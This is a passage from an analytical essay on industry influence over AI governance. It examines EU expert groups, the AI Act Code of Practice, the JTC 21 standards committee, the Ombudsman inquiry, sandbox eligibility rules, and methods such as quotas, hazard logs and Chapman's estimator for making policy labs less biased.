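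Participants nevertheless liked negotiated rulemaking. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, used interviews with 101 people who had taken part in eight negotiated EPA rules and 51 who had taken part in six conventional ones. The negotiators were more satisfied with both the process and the rule, and reported learning more. The finding on learning supports the case for policy labs, since it suggests that people learn things in discussion that they don't learn from written comments. But the EPA chose which rules to negotiate, probably those on which agreement looked possible, and the interviewees were judging their own learning. Coglianese also doubted that satisfaction is the right measure, because the participants can all be happy with a rule that is bad for people who were not there.

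### When influence becomes capture

Writers on AI use the term "regulatory capture" for very different things. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies it only when a policy goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, a company that talks officials into a good rule has not captured them, and neither has one that lobbies hard for a bad rule and fails.

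Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly American, in January and February 2024. Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss) in 15 of the interviews, ordinary advocacy in 13 and influence through academic research in 10. One interviewee described companies hosting workshops with policymakers to frame which harms from AI matter most. A company that convened a policy lab could easily do the same.

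Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or none at all. Only three discussed the older theory of capture, in which large firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

The phrase "against the public interest" makes this definition hard to apply. Preventing harm came up as a goal of regulation in 15 interviews, but the experts also named 13 other goals, none in more than seven interviews. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts fairness first may disagree about whether the same amendment counts as capture. The study also has a selection problem, because Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time, so the companies under discussion could not give their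 side.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has a much broader scope. It lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsorship of events and officials' adoption of industry's framing. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Identifying them took a lot of judgment. Two annotators read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common until they discussed it. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

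Under their scheme, a private meeting counts as a mechanism even if nothing comes of it, so the list is useful for deciding what to look for in a lab, such as who paid for the venue. The stricter definition is better for judging how a lab or drafting group affected a rule, because it requires looking at the outcome.

### The red lines of the EU's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members and asked it to write ethics guidelines. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, that industry was heavily over-represented and that the group included only four ethicists. Industry did not necessarily hold a majority, because the group also included academics from other fields, consumer organisations and digital rights campaigners.

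Metzinger and a machine-learning expert from the retailer Zalando were responsible for proposing "red lines" for the guidelines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger says that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked in a friendly way whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable", and that many of the industry representatives then insisted on removing the red lines altogether. The published guidelines still discuss citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, but as "critical concerns".

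This is direct testimony that industry members asked for a specific change and that the text then changed. It comes from one disappointed participant, but he also called the guidelines the best of their kind in the world, so he is harder to dismiss as an opponent. Members could also reasonably have supported the change on the grounds that bans were a matter for legislators, since the group was writing voluntary guidelines and had no power to prohibit anything.

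Later events weaken the claim that industry got what it wanted. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act then prohibited social scoring by both public bodies and companies, along with several other practices, and these bans have applied since February 2025. The Act does less about Metzinger's other red lines. It does not cover military systems, and it contains no general ban on AI that people cannot control.

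The case therefore shows that industry could soften a document it helped to write, but not that the softening carried over into law, because Parliament and the member states also shaped the law and listened to people who had not been in the group. If a policy lab's findings went straight into guidance, they would do so without this second round of review.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act left many of the details for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting. Many were academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

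This was one of the most open exercises in AI rule-making by number of participants. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest and that the Commission received 430 submissions. But the model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which other stakeholders did not attend. A list of participants would have made the process look balanced, even though a handful of companies had this extra access. Only those companies could describe from experience how they test a model before release, so some special access was hard to avoid.

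Birhane and colleagues write that the Code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". The third draft, published in March 2025, did make a change of this kind, moving risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that providers could choose to consider.

The final Code of July 2025 requires providers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have considerable discretion over which of these to analyse fully. The final Code therefore still covers human rights, but less firmly than the four named risks.

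The Code also kept several duties that are expensive for providers or restrict them. Signatories have to write a safety framework, report serious incidents within fixed deadlines and, in many cases, let independent outsiders evaluate their models. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These reactions would be hard to explain if providers had controlled the text.

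One can defend the treatment of discrimination on its merits. The Act's duties for the most capable models cover "systemic" risks that arise from the model's capabilities, whereas discrimination in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the system, and the Act has separate rules for that. A critic can answer that this moves the work from a few rich providers to many small deployers. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave a nearly identical example of regulatory capture, in which developers of general-purpose models face fewer requirements and deployers face more.

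The drafts were public, so anyone can see what changed between them, but outsiders can't tell why. Providers, governments and hundreds of others all commented on the same drafts, and any of them may have prompted a change that suits providers.

### The committee that writes AI standards

The AI Act leaves the technical detail of its requirements for high-risk systems to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. These standards may determine what the provider of a clinic's AI note-taker or an employer's hiring tool has to test and explain. The Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

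JTC 21 is the AI committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Neither publishes the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory looked for members online, mostly on LinkedIn, and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. The Observatory also counted the members of three national committees, which matter because national delegations hold the votes in JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reports what share of the members of these committees came from business.

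| Committee on AI standards | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 members) | 50% | about 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 58% | not given | fewer people than Philips has branches on the committee |

The count for JTC 21 may be biased, because some kinds of member have more reason than others to mention the committee online. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat, while a trade union official gains little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to suspect such a bias.

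The Commission says that the committee has more than 200 registered experts. If there are exactly 200, the business share is 39 percent if none of the 57 missing people represents business, and about 68 percent if all of them do. The 55 percent figure may well be close to the truth, but the method can't rule out that business representatives are a minority.

### Two official answers about the numbers

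The European Commission has given two different descriptions of the membership of JTC 21. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature, since standards are highly technical. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025.

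The membership may have changed between the two answers, or the two may have classified consultants differently. If all 24 consultants in the campaigners' count had described themselves as independent, business's share would fall from 55 to 38 percent, and it would lose its majority with no change in membership. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays them, and consultants on the committee do not have to declare their clients publicly. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how it classified consultants.

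Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the company representatives were European, from fields as different as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter worked for American corporations, which is about 13 people, the same number as civil society had. These totals do not support the simplest version of the complaint, that large American technology companies hold most of the seats. The count also does not separate providers of AI from deployers, so some of the corporate members may be deployers who know at first hand how a system fails in use.

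The evidence that large companies have disproportionate influence comes from people who took part. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". An officer on a national committee said that about twenty of its members follow the work and at most five write the standards. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a long-standing participant, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the first text.

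A campaign group selected the interviews behind these accounts, and several are anonymous. The accounts are still plausible, and the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit organisations, even when the non-profits do everything they can.

Industry's influence has some counterweights. An EU-funded association of small businesses convenes the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. But the four bodies that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote, nor do the seven Commission officials who observe the committee.

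### A standard that industry wanted

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. In a dispute in JTC 21, American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt this standard, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee. Companies that already followed it would have had little left to do to meet the Act's requirement.

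Other experts objected that the standard concerns an organisation and its processes, while the Act concerns products. The standard's definition of risk was also a problem because it covers risks to the organisation, so a company could have weighed people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. One expert recalled that nobody had challenged this definition at international level until the European committee had to apply it to a law.

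JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission made its own assessment and ruled the international standard unsuitable for this part of the Act. Industry had most of the seats, the draft and an employee as editor, but did not get the standard adopted unchanged. The episode also suggests why it matters who is in the group, since it took a group with different members and a legal text in front of it to notice a definition that a more corporate group had accepted.

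The companies may also have gained from delay. The argument held up work on quality management by more than a year, and some of those interviewed suspected that this was the aim. Only one of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues raised the possibility of deliberate obstruction, and that expert was also talking about AI standards bodies. Slow progress doesn't prove obstruction, though, because good-faith disagreement about a difficult text also takes time.

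It is too early to judge the finished standards. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet published a reference to any harmonised standard for the Act. Its review of the drafts a year earlier had found problems with their scope, structure and the level of detail in the technical requirements.

### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules on transparency and balance like those for its own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Commission had said it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produced them, even though the Court of Justice expects it to monitor their work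 in detail.

In its reply, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the work and check the result, but it rejected the proposed rules. Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning people with an interest, but a much weaker one to naming them. Against naming them, the Commission mainly cited the standards bodies' confidentiality rules and commercial interests. Its officials could not have named everyone's employer in any case, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

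By April 2026 the replies had satisfied Anjinho on several matters, including the efforts to make the process inclusive. The European Ombudsman's letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, requested a meeting about the remaining questions, mainly whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase the participation of civil society. She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more transparent. The European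 Ombudsman's news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

Anjinho was judging the Commission's conduct and found that it supervised the committee properly. That is reassuring mainly about the later stage, when public officials check what a largely private group has written. It does not establish that the committee is balanced or that its drafts are good. Nor does the request for more openness imply that companies have distorted the standards.

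### The Digital Omnibus

Delays in JTC 21 became one argument for changing the Act. Providers were due to comply with the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but the standards describing how to comply were not ready.

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day. But in November the Commission proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, which has since become law.

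| What the companies asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A two-year delay for high-risk systems | A delay of 16 months for most, and of 12 months for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |
| A two-year delay for general-purpose models | No delay; the duties began to apply in August 2025 |

The companies thus got a substantial part of one request but not the other. The order of events is consistent with the idea that they influenced the Commission, especially since it had refused at first. But politicians, including Sweden's prime minister, had also asked for a pause, and the missing standards were a real problem. In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about their delay and had urged the standards bodies to act. Unclear duties were probably a greater risk for a small provider without a legal department than for a large one.

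The delay may therefore have been right even though industry wanted it. But until December 2027, it leaves people outside industry, such as job applicants rejected by a biased tool, without the protection of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

It is harder to establish how much the Reality Checks, the Commission's meetings with mainly companies, contributed to this. Commissioners also hold "implementation dialogues", at which a somewhat wider range of organisations can speak. The open letter shows that the companies' main demand was public months before the Commission made its proposal, so officials did not need a workshop to hear it. A Reality Check could still have added practical detail that made the demand more persuasive, such as what a firm cannot finish without a standard. The complaint about the meetings' transparency matters because outsiders cannot test this without knowing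 who attended each meeting, what they asked for and which requests nobody else had made.

The package's language resembles the arguments about simplification and regulatory burden that Birhane and colleagues label "red tape". These arguments were the second most common justification in the articles they studied, after the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Such an argument is weak evidence of capture, because some rules are needlessly burdensome.

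Anjinho has also examined how the Commission prepares urgent legislation, including an earlier simplification package known as Omnibus I. According to EU Reporter, she recommended that the Commission always prepare urgent proposals in a "transparent, evidence-based, and inclusive" way, and suggested that it clarify its minimum standards for consulting stakeholders when time is short. Haste favours groups that already have contacts among officials, as industry did in the EPA's files.

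## Which ways of choosing participants reduce the bias?

Officials in a hurry tend to invite people they already know. A convenor with more time can choose participants more fairly, or accept an unbalanced group and make the lab's findings easier to check. Nobody seems to have run the same AI lab with and without any of these remedies, so the arguments for them rely on their use elsewhere and on arithmetic.

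### Open calls

An open call recruits participants through a public notice instead of the convenor's contacts. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* recommends open calls over invitations for pilot regulation, the trial rules that firms can volunteer to follow without a selection procedure. In one Canadian pilot, flight schools used light sport aircraft for training, which the rules normally prohibit. Transport Canada used the data on reliability, emissions and noise to help decide whether to change the rules permanently.

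Even a voluntary scheme can favour some applicants over others. The EU's pilot regime for trading financial instruments on distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, began in March 2023. Firms must apply for permission to take part and justify each exemption they request, which is easier for those with a legal department.

Even an open call that reached everyone could still produce a biased sample, because people are free to ignore it. In the earlier example of the AI note-taker, half of the large organisations accepted an invitation but only a fifth of the small ones did, so the average rating was 4.4 instead of the true 5.1, even though both groups were invited at the same rate.

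Small organisations are also less likely to hear about a call in time. In November 2026 the Commission sought deployers to test a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers of high-risk AI systems will have to complete before using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported the call on 24 November, so a clinic that relied on the newsletter had ten days to find someone to do the work before the 4 December deadline for volunteers. Still, this is a rare case of policy prototyping aimed at deployers, and written feedback on the template is open until 15 January 2027.

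### Quotas from a list of deployers

A quota fixes the mix of participants before invitations go out. The convenor divides a list of deployers into groups that probably have different experiences, then draws names at random from each group until its seats are full. In the note-taker example, a lab with 20 seats would reserve 6 for large organisations and 14 for small ones. At the same acceptance rates, the convenor would need to send and follow up about 82 invitations, 12 to large organisations and 70 to small ones. The expected average rating would then be 5.1, the true average.

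This works only if the organisations that accept resemble those that refuse. Suppose the small clinics with time to attend are also the ones with time to catch errors, so they rate the hazard 5 instead of 6. The lab's average would fall to 4.4, no better than with the open call.

Recruiters can also introduce bias when they fill a quota. A polling company recruited the 99 ordinary members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly to match the population by age, sex, class and region. In early 2018 the assembly removed seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. They might have matched the quotas, but people who know the same recruiter may well have other things in common.

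A lab looking for hazards needs different quotas from one that wants an accurate average. The first might reserve two of its 20 seats for interpreters, far more than their share of the people concerned.

The main obstacle to choosing participants at random is that a complete list of deployers rarely exists. The AI Act will help a little. According to Uuk, from 2 December 2027 deployers that have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. An authority could draw a lab's participants at random from those notifications. The list would leave out exempt deployers and those that ignore the law, but it would include organisations that the authority has never met.

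### Balance rules

Some laws hold officials accountable for the mix of people who advise them. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents, and generally requires open meetings and public records. In October 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken this law because all its members came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a notice about the violation. So a court can rule that a group is unbalanced, but the ruling may come after the group has done most of its work.

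The Act covers advice from a group as a whole. Officials can usually avoid it by asking each person for an individual opinion, so a US agency could run a policy lab outside the Act if the participants made no joint recommendations.

The European Commission's rules for its expert groups, adopted in 2016, require a public call for most members from outside government. They ask officials to seek a balanced membership only as far as possible, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. The AI Act has a firmer rule for its Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and member states on applying the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, the Forum's membership must be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, and its commercial members between small and larger companies.

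The Commission chose the Forum's 174 non-permanent members from more than 700 applications, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). Only 36 represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL, which supports civil society organisations, objects in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

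The figure of 36 does not prove a breach of the rule, because academics can also count as non-commercial. The two sides would be equal if academics and other non-commercial members held 51 more seats. The figure could even overstate the public-interest share, since many trade associations are also registered as non-profit. A law that requires balance without defining the categories does not settle this dispute. The rule may still have affected who leads the Forum. In November 2026 the Forum's members elected one co-chair to represent non-commercial views and another, from a Portuguese AI analytics company, to represent commercial ones.

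### Paid seats and separate sessions

Balancing the membership of a group does little to reduce bias if some members cannot afford to attend. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, used a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to create an AI taskforce in February 2025. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the taskforce has nine members from eight countries. They are learning how AI standards work so they can join the national committees that send delegations to JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. This is a shrewd use of the money, because the national delegations have votes and ANEC does not. The newsletter gives no example of a standard that changed as a result.

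Paying participants would add noticeably to the cost of a small lab. Paying ten people £400 each for one day would cost £4,000, close to the £4,644 cost of the whole health policy lab in Zambia. Payment can also create a new bias if it comes from the convenor, because participants who hope to be invited again may avoid criticising their host. A grant from an independent fund, like ANEC's, reduces that risk.

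A separate session can help people speak up who would stay silent in front of an employer or a provider. In the earlier calculation, such silence cut a 20-person lab's chance of hearing about a rare hazard from 33 to 18 percent. If nurses spoke freely once their managers left, that chance would return to 33 percent without adding participants.

In April 2025 the AI Standards Hub and JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness held an online workshop on the draft European standard for risk management. ETUC's newsletter says that selected civil society organisations heard from the standard's editors and could share their views. The workshop gave these organisations direct access to the editors, but the organisers still decided whom to invite.

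A lab can easily end up giving a group its own session instead of influence over the rule. To prevent this, CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from the University of Florence, recommends including representatives of patients, workers and other affected groups on the committees that make the decisions. It also recommends seeking out people who know nothing about AI or regulation, because professional representatives cannot replace them. In a lab, the nurses could meet alone first and then choose two colleagues to help draft the rule.

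### Checks on a lab's findings

If a convenor cannot avoid an unbalanced group, outsiders should at least be able to see the imbalance. A public register lists the members and meetings of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI advisory forum*. A useful list for a policy lab would also state whether each participant uses the system and how many people from each group declined to take part.

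With those numbers, an outsider could correct some of the bias. In the note-taker example, 120 of the 240 large organisations invited came, as did 35 of the 175 small ones. If the lab published the average rating for each group, 3 for the large organisations and 6 for the small ones, anyone who knew that there were 300 large and 700 small deployers could recalculate the overall average as 5.1. The correction would not help if the small organisations that came were unlike other small organisations. Publishing a full list of names could deter a nurse from taking part, so a lab might publish her role and type of employer instead.

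A hazard log keeps the same sort of information for each hazard. Someone writes down each hazard as it comes up, what kind of participant raised it, whether that person saw it happen and what became of it. These entries are invented:

| Hazard | Raised by | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software confuses two medicines | Doctor at a small clinic | Saw it several times | In the report |
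| Drafts get worse when an interpreter is present | Interpreter | Saw it twice | Left out as too specific |
| Hackers could steal patients' records | Provider's engineer | Expects it | In the report |

The log makes it harder for the report's writer to quietly drop an awkward hazard. Readers can also see whether every first-hand account came from one kind of participant. The worksheets from the British policing workshop came close to such a record, but mixed groups filled them in and nobody recorded who raised which concern. Keeping a log takes little more than a careful note-taker's time. If only one nurse attended, though, the label "nurse" identifies that person, so a small lab may have to use broader categories.

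Recording dissent keeps the objections of outvoted members visible. In the Commission's expert groups, members who vote against an opinion or abstain can have a summary of their reasons attached to it. Thomas Metzinger had to use a newspaper article to object to the missing "red lines" in the EU's ethics guidelines after they came out. An attached dissent would have reached the guidelines' own readers. But recording dissent helps only participants who feel able to disagree, and a small company that depends on a large one may prefer not to sign a dissent.

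A convenor can also compare the lab's hazards with a public database of AI incidents. If the database contains 15 distinct kinds of failure in AI note-takers and the lab found nine of them, it found 60 percent of the publicly known kinds, and the convenor can ask why the other six never came up. The comparison takes perhaps a few days of work. But such databases contain few errors that staff caught in private, because they depend heavily on news reports, so a lab could match every entry and still miss most of the failures nurses know about.

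### Estimating what two labs missed

Comparing the hazards found by two labs on the same question can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way: they catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one lab finds 12 hazards, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second lab found 4 of the first lab's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all hazards, its 10 imply a total of 30. Chapman's formula adjusts this for small numbers:

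*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hazards the two labs found, and *m* is the number they share. The result is 13 × 11 / 5 − 1, or about 28. Together the labs found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different hazards, so about 10 remain unseen.

The standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 14 to 41, but the labs have already found 18 hazards, so the realistic range is 18 to 41. The estimate also depends on how the analyst decides whether two reports describe the same hazard. One lab might report that "drafts get medicines wrong" and the other that the software confuses two particular names. Counting 5 shared hazards instead of 4 lowers the estimate to 23, and counting 3 raises it to 35.

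The formula assumes that the second lab is no more likely to find a hazard if the first lab found it. Recruiting both labs' participants from the same pool breaks this assumption, because both labs hear only about the hazards that people in that pool know about. The overlap between their findings is then misleadingly large, and the estimate of the total is too low. The true total in each row of the table is 40 hazards.

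| How the labs find hazards | Each lab finds | Shared | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab has a 50% chance of finding any hazard | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| Both recruit from a pool that knows only 20 of the hazards, and each has a 50% chance of finding those | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Half the hazards are easy to find (80% chance) and half are hard (10%) | 18 | 13 | 25 |
| One lab consists of nurses and the other of managers; each has a 50% chance of finding half the hazards and a 10% chance of finding the other half | 12 | 2 | 55 |

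If the labs recruit only managers from large hospitals, the estimate of 19 is a fairly good count of the hazards those managers know, but it doesn't measure what interpreters or patients know. The third row shows that the estimate can be too low even with well-chosen participants, because both labs tend to find the obvious hazards.

Choosing very different groups for the two labs causes the opposite error. A lab of nurses and a lab of managers find few of the same hazards, so the formula gives an estimate of 55. Such a pair is still useful because together the labs find 22 hazards, compared with 15 for the two labs that share a pool. A convenor who wants a good estimate should draw both groups at random from the whole list of deployers, while one who mainly wants to find hazards should choose different groups and be wary of the estimate.

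A second lab roughly doubles the cost. It is cheaper to split 20 participants into two groups of ten and estimate the total number of hazards by comparing the lists they make before talking to each other. Because both groups come from the same pool, the estimate is best read as a minimum. If it is still well above the number of hazards on the combined list, the lab probably has more hazards to find.

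### Who gets into the AI Act's sandboxes

EU member states must set up national AI sandboxes, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027. The AI Act requires common principles on who may take part, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 58*, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page in a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the preamble to those rules. According to the preamble, the sandboxes are open to any provider or prospective provider that meets the conditions. Small companies get priority, and both they and public bodies normally pay nothing. Rejected applicants can appeal.

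These terms should reduce the advantage of large providers over small ones, but they do much less for deployers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a December draft of the rules, would have admitted deployers only in partnership with a provider. It would also have required the system to be new to the market, unless the provider planned to modify it substantially. Under that draft, a clinic that had used an AI note-taker for two years could not have entered by itself, although the provider could have entered without the clinic.

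The Florence note appeared two months before the final rules. It draws on a May 2026 workshop and later written contributions, and proposes a different emphasis.

| Question | Commission's draft, December 2025 | Florence proposals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply? | Providers, alone or with deployers and others | Consider also non-profits, such as a trade union that builds a system for its members |
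| How should authorities choose? | Need for the sandbox, potential for learning, public interest, maturity and economic viability, innovation | Genuine uncertainty, effects on fundamental rights, public interest, willingness to work with affected people |
| What goes into the exit report? | Issues examined and how they were resolved, serious incidents, lessons | Also failures, unresolved issues and how participants identified and reduced risks |
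| Who can read it? | The public, if the participant agrees; the authority may publish non-confidential findings anyway | Everyone, in a substantive public version; regulators keep confidential technical details |

The draft's criterion of economic viability favours well-funded applicants, and its test of innovation favours new products over familiar ones that fail in known ways. The final preamble is somewhat broader, because it counts better safety performance and stronger protection of fundamental rights as innovation and lets authorities add criteria if they can justify them. An authority might therefore be able to favour providers that bring along a hospital or bank that will use the system. That would be a simple way to get some frontline safety knowledge into a scheme designed for providers.

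The Florence contributors also suggest that each applicant name the problem its project will test. They warn against criteria that reward rich companies looking for something close to an official endorsement. However, their own group was rather narrow. The 18 contributors named in the note come mostly from universities and public bodies, and none is listed as representing patients or a trade union. In addition, the EU project that supported their work exists to support AI sandboxes.

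### Reporting failures

Selective publication can bias a sandbox's findings even if the authority has chosen its participants well. If companies can keep an exit report private, as the draft allowed, those that did badly have the most reason to do so. The published reports would then make the systems look safer and the rules easier to follow than they are. The authority can reduce this bias by using its power to publish non-confidential findings.

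The Florence contributors recommend treating a lack of reported failures as a sign that participants are leaving something out. They want sandboxes to collect figures such as how often staff override a system and how often they catch its errors, because these are more reliable than companies' own accounts of their compliance. Buscemi and colleagues likewise want authorities to keep negative results and report them in comparable forms. They cite Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms improved the wider regulatory system.

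A more debatable Florence proposal would have participants agree in advance that nobody may use a failed case to argue for weaker rules. This has a sensible aim, which is to prevent a company from failing on purpose and then complaining that compliance is impossible. But if ten clinics try to compare every AI draft with a full transcript and none can manage it, the rule may need to change. The contributors' distinction between simplification, which makes a rule clearer, and relaxation, which lowers the standard, is more useful. A regulator could replace the full comparison with a check of medicines and doses, then test whether the check catches as many dangerous errors.

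This distinction matters more now that governments are looking to sandboxes for ideas about simplifying the law. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission's September 2026 proposal for a Council recommendation on sandboxes "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". If the law changes in response to sandbox findings, participating companies will have more influence over it than others.

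### The objection from speed

Critics can argue that balance rules slow a lab down and drive companies away. The Advisory Forum's slow start gives this some support. The call for members came out in September 2025, but the Forum did not meet until 19 June 2026. In April, 35 organisations and researchers were still asking when it would start, according to ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). Many of those waiting were the people the balance rule was supposed to help. The need to balance over 700 applications may have caused some of the delay, but ordinary administrative slowness could explain it equally well.

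Ahern points out that entry to an AI Act sandbox is voluntary and that a provider can use harmonised standards and the ordinary conformity assessment instead. A sandbox cannot relax the Act for participants, though its protection from fines has some value. Meetings with campaigners and a public record of its failures might be enough to persuade a company not to apply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports advice from Claudio Novelli and colleagues to balance eligibility criteria with other design choices in order to attract innovators.

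Nobody knows how many companies a balance rule would deter. The Florence contributors found little robust economic analysis of what participants gain from sandboxes, and recommend that authorities commission some. They also advise short, predictable timetables, because long procedures are hardest on small organisations. A slow balance rule could therefore deter the clinics it was meant to include. EU governments seem to share some of this concern. In their recommendation on sandboxes, announced on 4 December 2026, they ask member states to keep administrative burdens low, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

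The objection is strongest against rules that require a fully balanced group of participants before a lab can start, and weak against keeping a hazard log or counting who declined, which take hours rather than months. A regulator who only wants to know how AI note-takers fail can reasonably begin with whichever clinics are available, keep a log and look for the missing groups later. If the lab will rank the hazards or draft a rule, waiting for a balanced group is easier to justify, because the result will affect the people left out.
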